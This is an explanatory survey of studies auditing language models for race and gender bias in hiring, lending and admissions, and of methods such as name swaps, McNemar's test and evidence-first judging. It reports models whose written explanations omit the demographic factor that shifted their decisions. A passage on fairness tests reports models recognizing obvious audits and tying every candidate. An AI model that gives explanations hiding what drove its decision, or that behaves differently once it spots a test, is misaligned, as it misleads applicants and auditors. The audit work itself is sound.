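*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made interview decisions on 111 real IT résumés when the candidates' names and pronouns were changed. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

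Race and gender made almost no difference to interview rates when the prompt was short and generic. When the researchers added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps persisted when the researchers used Meta's description of its culture without the passages about diversity.

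Asking for reasons had an unpredictable effect. With Meta's description in the prompt, the three models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering (*chain of thought*), but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this last test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected almost everyone.

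Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and again found no mention of either.

The omission of race from the explanations tells us little by itself, because an unbiased model wouldn't mention race either, and a prompt that warns against discrimination probably discourages mentioning it. But the omission means that an employer who reads only the explanations would find nothing wrong, and would have to swap the names to discover the gap.

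Karvonen and Marks print one of the changed decisions in full. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, a Black woman, and rejected Todd Baker, a White man with the same résumé.

| Fact in the résumé | Williams (interview) | Baker (reject) |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 years in IT | Strength | Strength |
| Awards | Not mentioned | Strength |
| Military and government career | A concern, but the skills are transferable | Part of the reason for rejection |
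| Résumé format | A minor flaw | Part of the reason for rejection |
| No location given | Not mentioned | Possible problem |

The model noted the same concerns about the format and the government career in both write-ups, but treated them as decisive only for Baker. Most of the difference is therefore in how it weighed the evidence, although its choice of evidence also hurt Baker by leaving out his location. An auditor who counted only strengths might conclude that the model treated Baker well, because it mentioned his awards but not Williams's.

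One pair can't show whether the model was responding to race, gender or something else about the names. Some of the 63 changes were probably random, since a borderline résumé could easily get a different decision on a rerun. The evidence of bias comes from the overall gap in interview rates, which was 10 to 11 points in this setting.

### Finding the factors automatically

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that looks for other influences as well. It searches for an *unverbalized bias*, a factor that systematically changes a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites as a reason. "Bias" here means only a systematic effect, and the user has to judge whether it is unfair. The program works as follows:

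1. OpenAI's o3 reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or a formal tone. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. GPT-4.1-mini edits each application into two versions, one that has the factor and one that lacks it or has its opposite.
3. GPT-5.2 checks a sample of these pairs for other important changes. The program drops the factor if more than a quarter of the pairs fail.
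4. The tested model makes a decision on both versions of each application, and a statistical test checks whether the changed decisions lean in one direction.
5. GPT-5-mini reads the explanations for the changed decisions. If more than 30% cite the factor as a reason, the program drops it.

Before the fourth step, the program also drops factors that the model cites in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications.

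The check on the edits removed 42% of the suggested factors. One removed factor, suggested by o3, was a possible preference for longer résumés. The shortened versions had lost achievements as well as words, so favouring the longer version could have been reasonable.

The statistical test is *McNemar's test*, which is designed for matched pairs. Let *b* be the number of applications that the model approves only with the factor, and *c* the number it approves only without it. If the factor has no effect, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test statistic is:

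χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The formula leaves out applications that get the same decision in both versions. For a single test, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Arcuschin and colleagues tested many factors, so they divided the 5% threshold by the number of factors. With 100 factors, the statistic would have to exceed about 12.

In one published result, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 1,490 loan applications and approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often than majority applicants with the same finances, a net difference of about 89 decisions. The published p-value implies that about 150 decisions differed between the two versions of an application, with roughly 120 favouring the minority version and 30 the majority version. McNemar's test statistic is about (120 − 30)² ÷ 150 = 54, far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

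### One debt ratio, two readings

Arcuschin and colleagues' main example is another loan decision by Claude Sonnet 4. The two versions of the application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. It didn't cite religion in either explanation, but in both it discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes towards debts. It described the ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the application, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it.

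Over the whole test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its explanations cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions, well below the 30% limit. Arcuschin and colleagues report a sample of 2,500 applications, but their confidence interval is too wide for that number and fits about 1,500 better.

In the other examples, the models also interpreted the same facts differently for different applicants. Gemini 2.5 Flash called an SAT score of 1130 a "significant hurdle" for a male university applicant, but suggested that the same score might not fully reflect a female applicant's academic potential. When evaluating a janitor's loan application that reported an income of $156,564, Claude Sonnet 4 questioned the figure and raised the possibility of fraud if the applicant was Caucasian, but called the income strong if he was African American.

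The two janitor explanations differ in the evidence they include as well as the weight given to it, because only one describes the income as implausible for the job. The applications are synthetic, which probably explains the odd combination of job and salary, but a careful loan officer would have questioned it for either applicant.

McNemar's test shows that religion affected the decisions, but the quotations don't show that religion changed how the model read the debt ratio before it decided. A model that rejects an application has to give a reason for rejecting it, so any changed decision will probably come with a changed explanation. If Claude Sonnet 4 had approved an application on one run and rejected the identical application on another, it might well have described the ratio in the same two ways.

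Reruns would help to show whether the model's reading of the facts leads to its decision or is written to justify it. An auditor could collect applications that get different decisions on different runs with no change in religion, and compare their explanations with those from the religion test. If the explanations differ in the same way in both sets, the model is probably writing whatever justification the decision requires. The explanation would then be a consequence of the bias rather than its cause, though the applicant would still have good reason to complain about the decision.

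### Who the decisions favoured

In the hiring test, Arcuschin and colleagues found a gender effect in five of the seven models, always in favour of women, and a race effect in five models, always in favour of Black candidates or Black-sounding names. The models, all released by the end of 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. Any effects on loans and university admissions also favoured women and minority applicants. Across all three tasks, the effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points.

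The racial effects in hiring run in the opposite direction to the gap Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers. An auditor who tests only for bias against women or Black applicants would miss most of the effects in these models. But some of the other effects would hurt people who already face disadvantages. Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in flawless English, and both Gemma models also favoured a formal tone.

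The direction of bias can depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, given identical résumés, a model was more likely to hire a woman and rated her more qualified, but recommended lower pay. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) says that scores favouring women are widespread, but that ChatGPT repeated male-oriented language from some job adverts when assessing candidates.

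About a third of the 52 effects that Arcuschin and colleagues report have confidence intervals that include zero. Their method for calculating the intervals treats the two versions of an application as unrelated samples. McNemar's test uses the pairing and can detect smaller differences, so an interval that includes zero doesn't necessarily conflict with a significant result on that test.

### Citing a factor and using it

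The 30% limit separates influences a reader could notice from those that would stay hidden. A factor that passes isn't necessarily more harmful than one that fails. In one test, moving a candidate's address to the job's city raised the interview rate by 20 percentage points, but the program dropped this factor because the model always discussed it.

The exact limit probably doesn't matter much, since models tended to cite a factor either rarely or most of the time. Only 8% of the factors that the program checked after decisions changed had citation rates between 20% and 40%. Recognising a citation is harder than setting the limit. GPT-5-mini agreed with human judges on 84% of a sample of 100 explanations, and when it disagreed, it tended to count what the judges considered a passing mention as a citation.

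The program found no unverbalized biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's university admissions decisions, largely because it had already dropped 87% of the factors. Grok may have been just as biased as the other models but mentioned the factors more often. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes inferred an applicant's race from a name and counted it as adding diversity. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted the applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

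A model can also mention a factor that barely affects its choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers, with made-up labels describing who wrote each one. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but its choices barely changed when the researchers swapped the labels. On short stories, swapping the labels "educated" and "uneducated" shifted its choices by 74 percentage points, but it mentioned education only 13% of the time.

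Gender and ethnicity labels had no consistent effect on any of the six models. However, the models were judging a text by an unseen author, whereas a hiring decision is about the person. The 100 comparisons per condition were also too few to detect effects of the size Arcuschin and colleagues found.

### When the decision stays the same

Between 5% and 20% of the pairs of applications in Arcuschin and colleagues' tests got different decisions. The program doesn't analyze the explanations for the other 80% to 95%. If a model approves both versions of a loan application, but one explanation focuses on the applicant's debts and the other on the applicant's steady job, the program records no bias. A loan officer who reads the explanations might still offer the first applicant a smaller loan or ask for more documents.

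These unchanged pairs are also better evidence of biased emphasis. When a model approves both applications, it has no opposite results to justify, so a consistent difference between the explanations is harder to attribute to the decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues have released their code and raw results, so an auditor could reuse the pairs. The auditor would first keep the applications with matching decisions and separate the approvals from the rejections. They would then list the financial facts in each application, such as the income, credit score, debt ratio and loan purpose. For each explanation, they would record whether it mentions each fact and whether it counts the fact for or against the applicant. The person or program recording this shouldn't see the applicant's group.

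McNemar's test works here too, with mentions in place of approvals. Of the 1,490 applications in the ethnicity test, roughly 1,340 got the same decision in both versions. Suppose doubts about the applicant's income appear in the model's explanation only for the majority version in 60 of these pairs, and only for the minority version in 25. The statistic is (60 − 25)² ÷ 85 = 14.4, which is very unlikely to be chance if the auditor chose in advance to test mentions of income. The mention-rate gap is only 35 ÷ 1,340, or 2.6 percentage points, but it would be larger if the auditor counted only applications with a suspicious income.

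The existing data can't provide a proper noise floor because each version of an application got only one response. An auditor would need to rerun at least some of the applications unchanged. The results would also apply only to applicants whose decision didn't depend on their group, so these results would complement the test of changed decisions.

### Writing down the evidence first

If models find reasons to fit a decision, one remedy is to make them write down the evidence before they decide. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, in which a model compares two summaries of a document. The model first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supports each note with quotations, and can't change the notes afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and ranks them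 by score.

The researchers tested this on five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same language model, but the prompt labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. The researchers swapped the labels, had the model judge, and then revealed the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Asking them to consider the four criteria without fixing any notes made little difference. With Proof-Before-Preference, they changed their verdicts only 5% to 22% of the time.

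Part of this improvement comes from ties. Without labels, Proof-Before-Preference led the models to call 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs a tie, while models with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, and it also makes the verdict less likely to change when a label changes. But the procedure might help less with decisions that don't allow a tie, such as whether to approve a loan or which applicant gets the only interview slot.

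The model also sees the labels while it writes its notes. If a label affects which passages the model quotes, keeping the notes fixed during scoring preserves that bias. When evaluating job applications, for example, the model might note Washington's employment gap and Walsh's promotion, then score both sets of notes consistently. The final scores would have a clear basis in the quoted evidence, even though the selection of that evidence was biased.

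Tapwal and colleagues do have a measure that could help with this. They compare a model's explanations with and without misleading labels in cases where the verdict stays the same. Like Du and colleagues' study of essay feedback, the measure turns each text into a list of numbers. The distance between two explanations is:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

The study reports average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 and interprets them as substantial rewriting. These figures are hard to believe because, under the study's distance formula, 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be extraordinary for two explanations of the same verdict about the same summaries. Even with plausible numbers, the measure would show only that an explanation had changed, not which facts it had added or dropped. The study also has no confidence intervals and concerns labels on texts, not people.

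Stronger models may lose accuracy when they can see only the evidence they wrote down. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compare pairs of answers with known human preferences. In one procedure, the model cited evidence and chose an answer in a single response. In another, it wrote the evidence first, then gave its verdict in a separate request that included only that evidence. Separating the steps reduced agreement with the human preferences from 76.0% to 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 75.6% to 70.0% for GPT-5.

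Judging from the notes alone also made the verdicts less stable. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 18.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts, up from 10.9% with ordinary judging, and 15.9% of GPT-5's, up from 8.3%. The notes had probably left out details that the models needed. Some of the lost agreement with humans might also come from extra ties, which always counted as wrong because the humans had a preference in every pair. Singh recommends keeping the notes but letting the model see the original answers when it decides.

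A job applicant's original résumé includes their name, which can influence the model's decision. An employer could remove the name before the model writes its notes, then give it the notes and the anonymous résumé for the decision. This should prevent most of the direct influence of names, but other details can still reveal a person's group. When Karvonen and Marks added an alumni network to anonymous résumés, several open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory.

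Fixed notes also don't determine how much weight the model gives each fact. If a note gives the debt ratio as 35%, the model can still call it prohibitive for one applicant and acceptable for another. A bank could decide beforehand how much each range of debt ratios should count, much as an employer can commit to hiring criteria, but this is harder for judgments such as whether a military career suits a technology company.

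Karvonen and Marks tried another remedy that doesn't depend on instructions. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, or vectors. They found the direction in which these vectors differ on average between Black and White people, and another for men and women. While the model reads a résumé, their method moves each vector to a neutral midpoint along these directions. For one direction, the calculation is:

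new vector = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *m*)**u**

Here **v** is the original vector, **u** is the direction, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. In the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested, this reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. They measured its effect on decisions but didn't test whether it also made the explanations for Williams and Baker more alike. It requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't normally have.

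## Name-swap audits of AI scores, and how the audit shapes the answer

Researchers have run many more name-swap audits on AI scores and yes-or-no decisions than on AI write-ups. These audits show how well the method works, and an auditor of write-ups will run into most of the same problems. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) notes that people often call audit studies the "gold standard" for assessing discrimination. With AI systems, a positive result can be very convincing evidence of discrimination, but a negative result is usually weaker evidence of its absence than it seems.

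### Real applications with invented names

The 801 teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues used came from one Texas school district through a public records request. Each included a recorded interview, and the models were given the transcript and the résumé.

They first had GPT-3.5 rate the real applications and calculated impact ratios, much as a New York audit would. The results depended on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 5 out of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. At 4, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 the groups' pass rates were about equal.

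To separate bias from real differences between applicants, Gaebler and colleagues changed each applicant's name, title and pronouns, replaced the college with one of three large Texas universities, and masked details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. To check that the swap had worked, they asked the models for each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

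The eight models, from 2023 and early 2024, generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The differences were modest, roughly 0.2 standard deviations or less. In GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, dropped the written summary, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

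### A field experiment with models as the employers

In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger successor to Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted it by replacing the employers with 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictional applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same age, gender, education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They gave each model one applicant at a time and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to offer a phone interview.

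These are some of the gaps, where a positive number means that the model favoured White names:

| Decision-maker | Year | Gap in percentage points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human employers (Kline, Rose and Walters) | 2022 | +1.6 | Yes |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16 | No |
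| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | No |

None of the 13 models released since the start of 2024 significantly favoured White names. Gender showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku).

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality. But their panel had only one model from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they gave it different tasks. One asked for a summary and ratings of a long real application, and the other asked for a single word about a short invented profile. The task may therefore matter as much as the model's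 age.

The averages also hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. A gap of 3.01 points means that about 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black name and about 1,460 favoured the White one. Random instability should favour each name about equally often, so it can't explain the gap, but it could explain most of the changed decisions.

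Other recent audits mostly find small advantages for women and minority applicants, or no difference. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found that names suggesting White men got the lowest average hiring scores in all four tests that remained significant after correction, but by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, based on 18 models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no name bias by race or Indian caste in four models. They also describe a large 2025 experiment in which names suggesting Black men got lower scores at comparable qualifications, so the direction isn't settled.

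### One applicant, three formats

Some of this disagreement may come from the format of each audit's question. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

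The study used 12 fictional files in each domain from AgentFairBench and gave each file 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) rated each file from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked files in groups of four, with ties allowed. The study took 40,726 requests.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, in each combination of the three domains and three formats. No difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the reversal did not appear.

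To find out how large a bias they could have missed, Vohra and Ravikiran used *equivalence tests*, which test whether a difference is smaller than a limit chosen beforehand. They took their limits from the charity study. In hiring, they could rule out a rating advantage for Black names as large as the published 0.090 points. After collecting more data, they could also rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published 0.067 positions. They could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

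They also planted artificial biases in the triage rankings to see whether the analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller estimate included zero. The method can therefore find large biases reliably but small ones only sometimes.

The hiring ratings leaned slightly towards Black names, by 0.047 points, and the lending ratings by 0.045. A gap of 0.047 points is the same as raising about one rating in 21 by one point. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this could be a small but consistent advantage, and most other recent audits found a gap in the same direction. The gap may depend on asking the models for only a number. When two of the models could reason before they answered, their average hiring gap fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

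One of their checks shows how easily an audit can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points. But this check had paired names with files in a fixed pattern that put the Black names on weaker files. When they compared names on the same files, the difference fell to 0.01. An audit of write-ups would have the same flaw if more of Walsh's résumés than Washington's contained a promotion.

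### When the model can see the test

In some rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the model four copies of one file under names of different races. In others, they disguised the comparison by using files of different quality, and balanced the names so that each race appeared equally often with strong and weak files. As controls, they also ran both kinds of ranking without any racial difference.

Afterwards, the researchers showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. In one version the model chose from a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, and in the other it answered in its own words.

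| What the model had seen | Chose "fairness test" | Said so in its own words | Tied all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies, names of different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Four copies, only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Four different files, names of different races | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Four different files, names from one group | 74% | 5% | 0% |
| One file | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% | Not applicable |

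The models labelled the obvious audit a fairness test nearly every time, but they were just as likely to do so when the copies differed only in a hobby. They were probably responding to the duplicated file rather than to race. The list also prompted this answer, since the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of rankings that contained no racial contrast.

The ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, since the instructions allowed ties between equally strong applications, and identical files deserve one. But the ties make the obvious version of the test useless, because tying every set of copies doesn't show how a model would treat two real applicants.

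Real applicants don't submit identical résumés. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reworded one copy of each résumé without changing the qualifications, then added different signs of race and gender to the two copies. The nine models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models chose Black and female candidates more often.

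Forcing a model to choose between near-identical candidates can make a preference for position look like a preference for certain names. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when they could. When they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. As a result, candidates paired with an Anglo candidate were selected at 0.39 times the Anglo candidate's rate, far below the 0.8 ratio that federal guidelines use as a warning threshold. The disparity vanished when ties were allowed. A model that always picked the first candidate could produce the same ratio regardless of the names, if the Anglo candidate came first in 72% of the pairs (28 ÷ 72 = 0.39).

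Order also affected Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, which allowed ties but compared different files. Being listed first gave a file an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The margins of error are too wide to show that order mattered more, but an auditor who always listed Walsh first could easily mistake this effect for racial bias. Roy and colleagues also found that order changed which of two résumés a model selected.

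The last row of the table is the most useful for audits of write-ups. When a model had seen only one file, it never described the request as a fairness test in its own words. An auditor who requests Walsh's and Washington's write-ups separately therefore has much less reason to worry that the model will recognize the test than one who puts both résumés in the same prompt.

This doesn't rule out the problem, because the probe measured the model's answers to a direct question, not whether it detected signs of a test while rating. A model that did detect them might also change its prose, for example by mentioning the same facts in the same order for everyone or leaving out every employment gap. The mention-rate gap would then be smaller in the audit than in ordinary use. None of these studies measured that effect. An auditor could check for it by running the same pairs with a bare prompt and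 with the employer's real one. The hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared only after they added realistic details about the company.

### How a rating scale can create bias

In Gaebler and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 most often gave real applicants a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is close to the maximum. Suppose an evaluator's underlying score for a résumé is 3.6 under the name Walsh and 4.4 under the name Washington, and a promotion adds exactly one point to both. The Walsh score rises to 4.6. The Washington score should rise to 5.4, but the scale stops at 5, so the recorded gain is only 0.6. An auditor would conclude that the promotion counted for less under the name Washington, even though it added the same amount to both underlying scores.

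A ceiling on the scale can create a gap between recorded averages even when the underlying averages are equal. Suppose the evaluator's underlying score for Walsh is always 4.5, while its underlying score for Washington is 3.5 on half the runs and 5.5 on the other half. Both average 4.5, but if the scale stops at 5, the 5.5 is recorded as 5 and Washington's recorded average is (3.5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4.25. The gap comes from less consistent scoring of Washington, which may be a problem in itself, rather than from a lower underlying average.

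In *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, Yamauchi (2020) points out the more basic problem that the difference between two ordered categories isn't well defined. The step from 3 to 4 may not be equal to the step from 4 to 5. This affects any crossed design that subtracts one rating gap from another, including the police-chief experiment.

The numbers on the scale can also affect scores. When models scored texts for toxicity in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), they appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic" on scales that included negative numbers, and they put substantially more texts in the most toxic category. A shift that affected both names equally would not create a gap by itself, but it could create one by moving applicants' scores towards a ceiling. The study recommends repeating the main analysis on at least one other scale.

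Counting mentions avoids the problem of unequal steps, since a write-up either mentions the promotion or doesn't. But mention rates still can't go above 100%, so if nearly every write-up mentions a fact, a name has little room to make a difference. An auditor should therefore include some facts that the evaluator mentions only about half the time.

### Different cues, different answers

A name is only one way to signal race. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, also used explicit statements, dialect and earlier messages in a conversation. Names and earlier messages produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit statements often produced one. When GPT-5.2 answered the same legal questions, some cues led to more favourable advice for Black users and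 others to less favourable advice.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) report that this study used 14.8 million prompts, so a small sample can't explain the disagreement. The cues may explain part of it. In the dialect test, the White comparison was a prompt in standard American English with no other cue, so the two prompts differed in wording as well as in the race they suggested.

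Young and Matthews expected models to answer carefully when a prompt stated a patient's race and to show bias when only the name suggested it. In their larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference in pain ratings or opioid decisions that remained significant after correction, whichever cue was used. Their smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. So names and other cues don't always differ in whether they reveal a bias, and an auditor can't know in advance which cue will matter.

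Adding a cue to a text can also change other things about it, as happened with the consumer complaints that Priest tested. Two language models rewrote the complaints. The persona features that appeared in both models' rewrites explained only an estimated 1.6% of the variation in one system's responses to the same complaint. Much of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, the wording of the particular version, and the order of the answer options. If only one model had rewritten the complaints, Priest could have mistaken that model's habits for the effect of social class.

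Names signal more than race and gender. When Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in AgentFairBench, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but their impressions of social class followed race closely. Names also differ in how familiar or foreign they seem, and they suggest age. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were distinctive among babies born in the late 1970s, who were in their twenties when the experiment ran and are about 50 now. An auditor who reuses those names on a recent graduate's résumé may be testing how a model reacts to a mismatch between name and age. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in a pair the same stated age, which reduces this problem.

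Using several names per group helps separate a group effect from the effect of any one name. In Vohra and Ravikiran's data, dropping any one of the 40 names changed the main results by at most 0.02 standard deviations. But if every Black name on the list suggests a poorer family, adding more such names won't separate race from class. The auditor would need Black and White names that people associate with similar backgrounds, and should check those associations in the model being tested.

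### Asking some applicants for more

An *agent* is an AI system that can take steps such as requesting documents, so it can treat applicants unequally before it writes anything. In *Flowers*, the prosecution questioned the Black jurors it struck far more than the White jurors it accepted. AgentFairBench checks for a similar pattern by letting a model output that it would request one more piece of information before deciding.

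Anthropic's Haiku model did so for 16.7% of hiring files with Black women's names, 13.3% with Black men's, 10% with White men's and 8.3% with each of the other groups' names. In lending, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was also 8.3 percentage points, and in triage it was 2.8. None of these differences was significant.

The hiring result is weak evidence that Haiku treats the groups equally. Each group had only 60 responses, so the difference between 16.7% and 8.3% is the difference between ten requests and five. The margins of error run from 9% to 28% for Black women and from 4% to 18% for the lowest groups, so a substantial bias in either direction is still possible. Llama 3.1 8B made requests for 42% to 50% of the hiring files, again with no significant difference between groups.

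The test also gives the model no reply to its request, so the model decides without one. AgentFairBench doesn't store any text, so nobody can tell whether the model asked for a missing date or an explanation for an employment gap. A real agent would get an answer and add it to the record. If it asked only Washington about her gap, her write-up might discuss the gap at length because her record now contained more about it. An auditor of such an agent should therefore compare what it asks under each name before comparing the write-ups, or the bias will look like a legitimate difference between records.

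### Clues that remain without the name

Employers often respond to evidence of name bias by removing names. Gaebler and colleagues removed names from the real applications and found that the impact ratios barely changed. The models could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender from the rest of the material. *Beyond the Name* similarly found that models could recover an applicant's background from the prose of résumés without names.

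A name swap can't detect bias that works through these clues. If a résumé mentions a Black students' association, the clue appears in both copies, so its effect cancels out when the auditor compares them. An evaluator that deletes the name before reading would pass the audit even if it wrote coldly about everyone who belonged to such an association. The more of these clues the auditor removes from the record, the more possible sources of bias go untested. Gaebler and colleagues had good reason to replace the applicants' colleges, but as a result their swap couldn't show how a model treats graduates of historically Black colleges.

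An auditor can also swap such details, for example by changing the association to one with no racial connection. But these details are sometimes real evidence. Leading a students' association is a qualification that a write-up ought to mention, so the replacement has to involve the same role and the same amount of work.

### How much a name swap can prove

The best argument for name swaps is that the auditor doesn't need to know what a fair assessment would look like. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the applicant deserves a 3 or a 4, or whether the employment gap is worth a sentence, because the right answer is the same for both names. Reading the evaluator's explanations can't replace the swap, since Karvonen and Marks found gaps in interview rates that were never mentioned in the explanations. Names also appear on nearly every real application. If an evaluator reliably criticises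 people named Washington more than people named Walsh, the applicants named Washington lose out whether the model was reacting to race, class or unfamiliarity.

The best argument against relying on name-swap audits is that employers will want to use a clean result to certify an evaluator as unbiased, which the result can't justify. A clean result applies only to the names, records, prompt, format and model tested. Tonneau and colleagues show that using another cue for the same group can reverse the result, and Gaebler and colleagues show that the bias may occur even without a name. A clean result for scores is also weak evidence that the evaluator's text is unbiased. Roy and colleagues found that a model's decisions and its stated reasons often diverged, and that attempts to manipulate the model could make its reasons inconsistent even when the decision stayed the same.

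Both arguments are right, but they apply to different results. A consistent gap across many records and several names per group is strong evidence of unequal treatment, even if the cause is unclear. If there is no such gap, the auditor should at least run two more checks before telling an employer that the evaluator writes about both groups in the same way. The first is to plant a known bias and check that the method detects it. The second is to repeat the test with another cue, such as a club membership or a stated gender.

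## Measuring evidence selection: metrics, a worked example and statistical errors

An auditor who wants to know whether a name changes which facts an evaluator mentions has to decide what counts as a fact, and whether it helps or hurts the applicant, before generating any text. Otherwise it is too easy to find a difference and then think of a reason why it was unfair. The audit has five steps:

1. Collect the records and list the facts in each one.
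2. Label every fact favourable, unfavourable or neutral.
3. Make copies of each record that differ only in the name, using several names per group.
4. Request each write-up separately, with the same prompt and settings, and rerun every copy several times.
5. Hide the names and pronouns in the write-ups, shuffle them, and code which facts each one mentions.

The list should include facts that affect how readers understand other facts. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had open language models summarise interviews in which Americans told their life stories. One man described early academic success, followed by an addiction connected to his family. A summary left out the success and stated that his entire life had revolved around addiction. If the list had contained only the addiction, this summary would have counted as complete.

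The order of the facts should vary between records. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found that five language models summarising European Parliament debates systematically left out speeches from the middle. Both copies of a résumé list the facts in the same order, so order can't create a difference between names. But if the employment gap always comes halfway down the page, the evaluator may rarely mention it for anyone, leaving the audit little chance of detecting a difference.

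People who know the job should do the labelling. Roy and colleagues had 15 domain experts check the study's hiring criteria and the intended ranking of its résumé variants. If the experts disagree about how to label a fact, such as a long military career, the auditor can label it neutral and report its gap separately.

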